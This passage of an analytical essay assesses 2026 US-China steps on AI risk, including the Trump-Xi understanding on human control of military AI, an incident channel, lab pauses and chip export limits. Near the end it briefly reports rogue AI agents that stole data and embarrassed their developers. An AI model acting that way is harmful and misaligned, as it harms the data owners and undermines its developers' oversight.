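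Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that AI should never take major military action on its own. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA found no written statement after the talks that mentioned the agreement. The two governments would still have to decide which operations count as major and how much a human must do. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither has explained how anyone would verify compliance.

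China's account of the meeting was broader and vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi plans to attend (AiF, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). Anything new on AI is more likely to come from the two leaders than from the G20 as a whole. Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and the headline of Patrick (2026), *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, suggests that some of those involved saw the summit as a setting for the two leaders to meet months in advance.

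### What each step requires

The table sorts these responses by whether they call on anyone to talk, notify, test, slow or stop.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Kind | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August and September | Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Slow | No. Each company decides when to resume |
| September | Bills in Britain and the United States | Stop | Not unless legislators pass them |
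| 12 September onwards | Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Test | Only by the companies' own promises |
| 21 September | Declaration by 22 countries | Talk | No |
| 23 September | Security Council briefing | Talk | No |
| 25 September | US-China dialogue | Talk | Both governments promised to meet |
| 25 September | US-China incident channel | Notify | Both promised to set it up, without announcing what they must report |
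| 29 September | White House accord | Test | No. It is voluntary |
| 10 November | Exchange of testing methods, as Bessent expects | Test | No |
| 16 November | Tighter American limits on China's access to chips | Slow, but only China | Yes, under American export rules |
| 19 November | Humans involved in major military decisions | Limits one use of AI | Only by a spoken understanding |

The chip restrictions are the only step in the table with legal force, and the United States aimed them at China. The Commerce Department tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting. According to AsiaOne, they now cover advanced chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. A halt would also need controls on chips, but each government would have to accept limits on its own companies and let the other check compliance.

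Some of the other steps fit the early stages of the plan in MIRI's *Summary*. The military understanding roughly matches the plan's joint pledge on the uses of AI, and the incident channel would be one of its secure channels. Notifying each other of large training runs would be the natural next step, but a much harder one, because it means telling a competitor what you are about to build instead of what has already gone wrong.

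Early steps toward cooperation do not always lead to later ones. The Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing for more than twenty years after Moscow and Washington agreed to set up a hotline.

### Why the two governments held back

Officials and executives made versions of all three objections to the coalition argument in 2026, though some of the resistance fits none of them.

| Who | What they said or wrote | Which objection it expresses |
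|---|---|---|
| Trump, November | AI is "almost completely good", with some bad elements | The danger isn't clear |
| Trump, September | He was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead | The outside threat is China |
| Bessent, November | America's lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models | The outside threat is China |
| Chinese foreign ministry, September | Amodei's call for a slowdown was fearmongering and confrontation | The danger isn't clear, and the outside threat is the United States |
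| Global Times, September | Amodei's essay was a veiled appeal to contain China | The outside threat is the United States |
| Alexandr Wang, November | Humans could hardly control something a thousand times smarter | A superintelligence that already exists may not be defeatable |
| Michael Kratsios, September | The United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control" | None of the three |

The most common objection is about who the enemy is. Bessent's version is hard to answer with more incidents, because an attack by a Chinese model would strengthen his case for staying ahead. An attack by an American model would strengthen the same case in Beijing.

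Trump's view of whether AI is a threat is less fixed than his "hoax" remark suggests. In Shenzhen he told other leaders that "we have to be very careful" in managing AI's bad elements, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. But in the same speech he promised not to allow anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. He may accept that AI has dangers but think ordinary care is enough. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

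Xi sounds more willing to cooperate. In September he said that China and the United States compete in AI but have more reasons to work together, according to People's Daily Online's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). But keeping AI under human control is compatible with developing it as fast as possible, and Chinese officials had just attacked the most prominent American proposal to slow down. A country that is behind also gives up less by cooperating than the country in the lead does, so Xi's warmer words don't necessarily mean he is more worried.

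Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accepted dialogue but did not want it to "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Three days after the September agreement, the Chinese foreign ministry called for the UN to have a central role in governing AI. So even if the two governments agreed completely about the danger, they could still disagree about who should oversee a treaty.

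Wang's point is a reason not to build such a system, so it supports a halt more than it undermines one. But he works for a company that wants to build superintelligence, and he asked researchers to leave the "default path" rather than to stop.

### Rapid progress, or absorbed alarm?

Governments have already done a lot about AI without waiting for a catastrophe. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel ten weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Nobody had died in the attack, yet the agreement came faster than the notification convention after Chernobyl or the hotline after the Cuban missile crisis. When MIRI published *The Coalition* in November 2025, no bill like Sobel's or Sanders and Casar's was before the British Parliament or the US Congress.

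The comparison makes 2026 look slightly better than it was, because the earlier agreements had finished texts. Some of the progress also restored what already existed. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed, without rogue agents to prompt them, that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement was narrower than the one Bessent described, but the White House put it in writing.

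On the more pessimistic reading, governments and companies have responded to the alarm without changing course. They can point to a dialogue, an accord and a set of promised audits, which may reduce the pressure for anything stricter. Kitsch Liao, who studies China at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, expects something similar with military AI. He told VOA that deadly mistakes will keep happening until a catastrophic one makes everyone reconsider. He would rather governments worked out now how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

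A few months of evidence can't show which reading is right, mainly because talks are likely at this stage under either one. Suppose rivals on their way to a halt had a 90% chance of starting talks this quickly, and rivals who will never get beyond talking had a 70% chance. Someone who had put the probability of a halt at 20% should then raise it to about 24%.

After two earlier dangers, what governments had done at a similar point was a poor guide to what followed. Five months after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow had signed nothing, but within another five months they had agreed on a hotline and a test ban. Within five months of Hiroshima, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed to propose a UN commission on atomic energy, but the commission never brought the bomb under control.

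The incidents were also fairly mild. The agents of 2026 stole data and embarrassed their developers, who could still shut them down. A weak response to a small disaster doesn't show that governments would respond weakly to a large one. No one can separate the effect of the incidents from that of Coxon, Amodei, the campaigners and a trade negotiation that both presidents wanted to succeed.

Later events would help show which of the two readings is right. If either government used the channel to report an incident that embarrassed one of its own companies, or to give notice of a large training run, it would be accepting a real disadvantage for the sake of shared safety. If the dialogue met several times without defining what counts as an incident, the pessimists would look right. Finding out may take a year or more, and the four months up to Shenzhen were already a quarter of a 16-month warning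 period.
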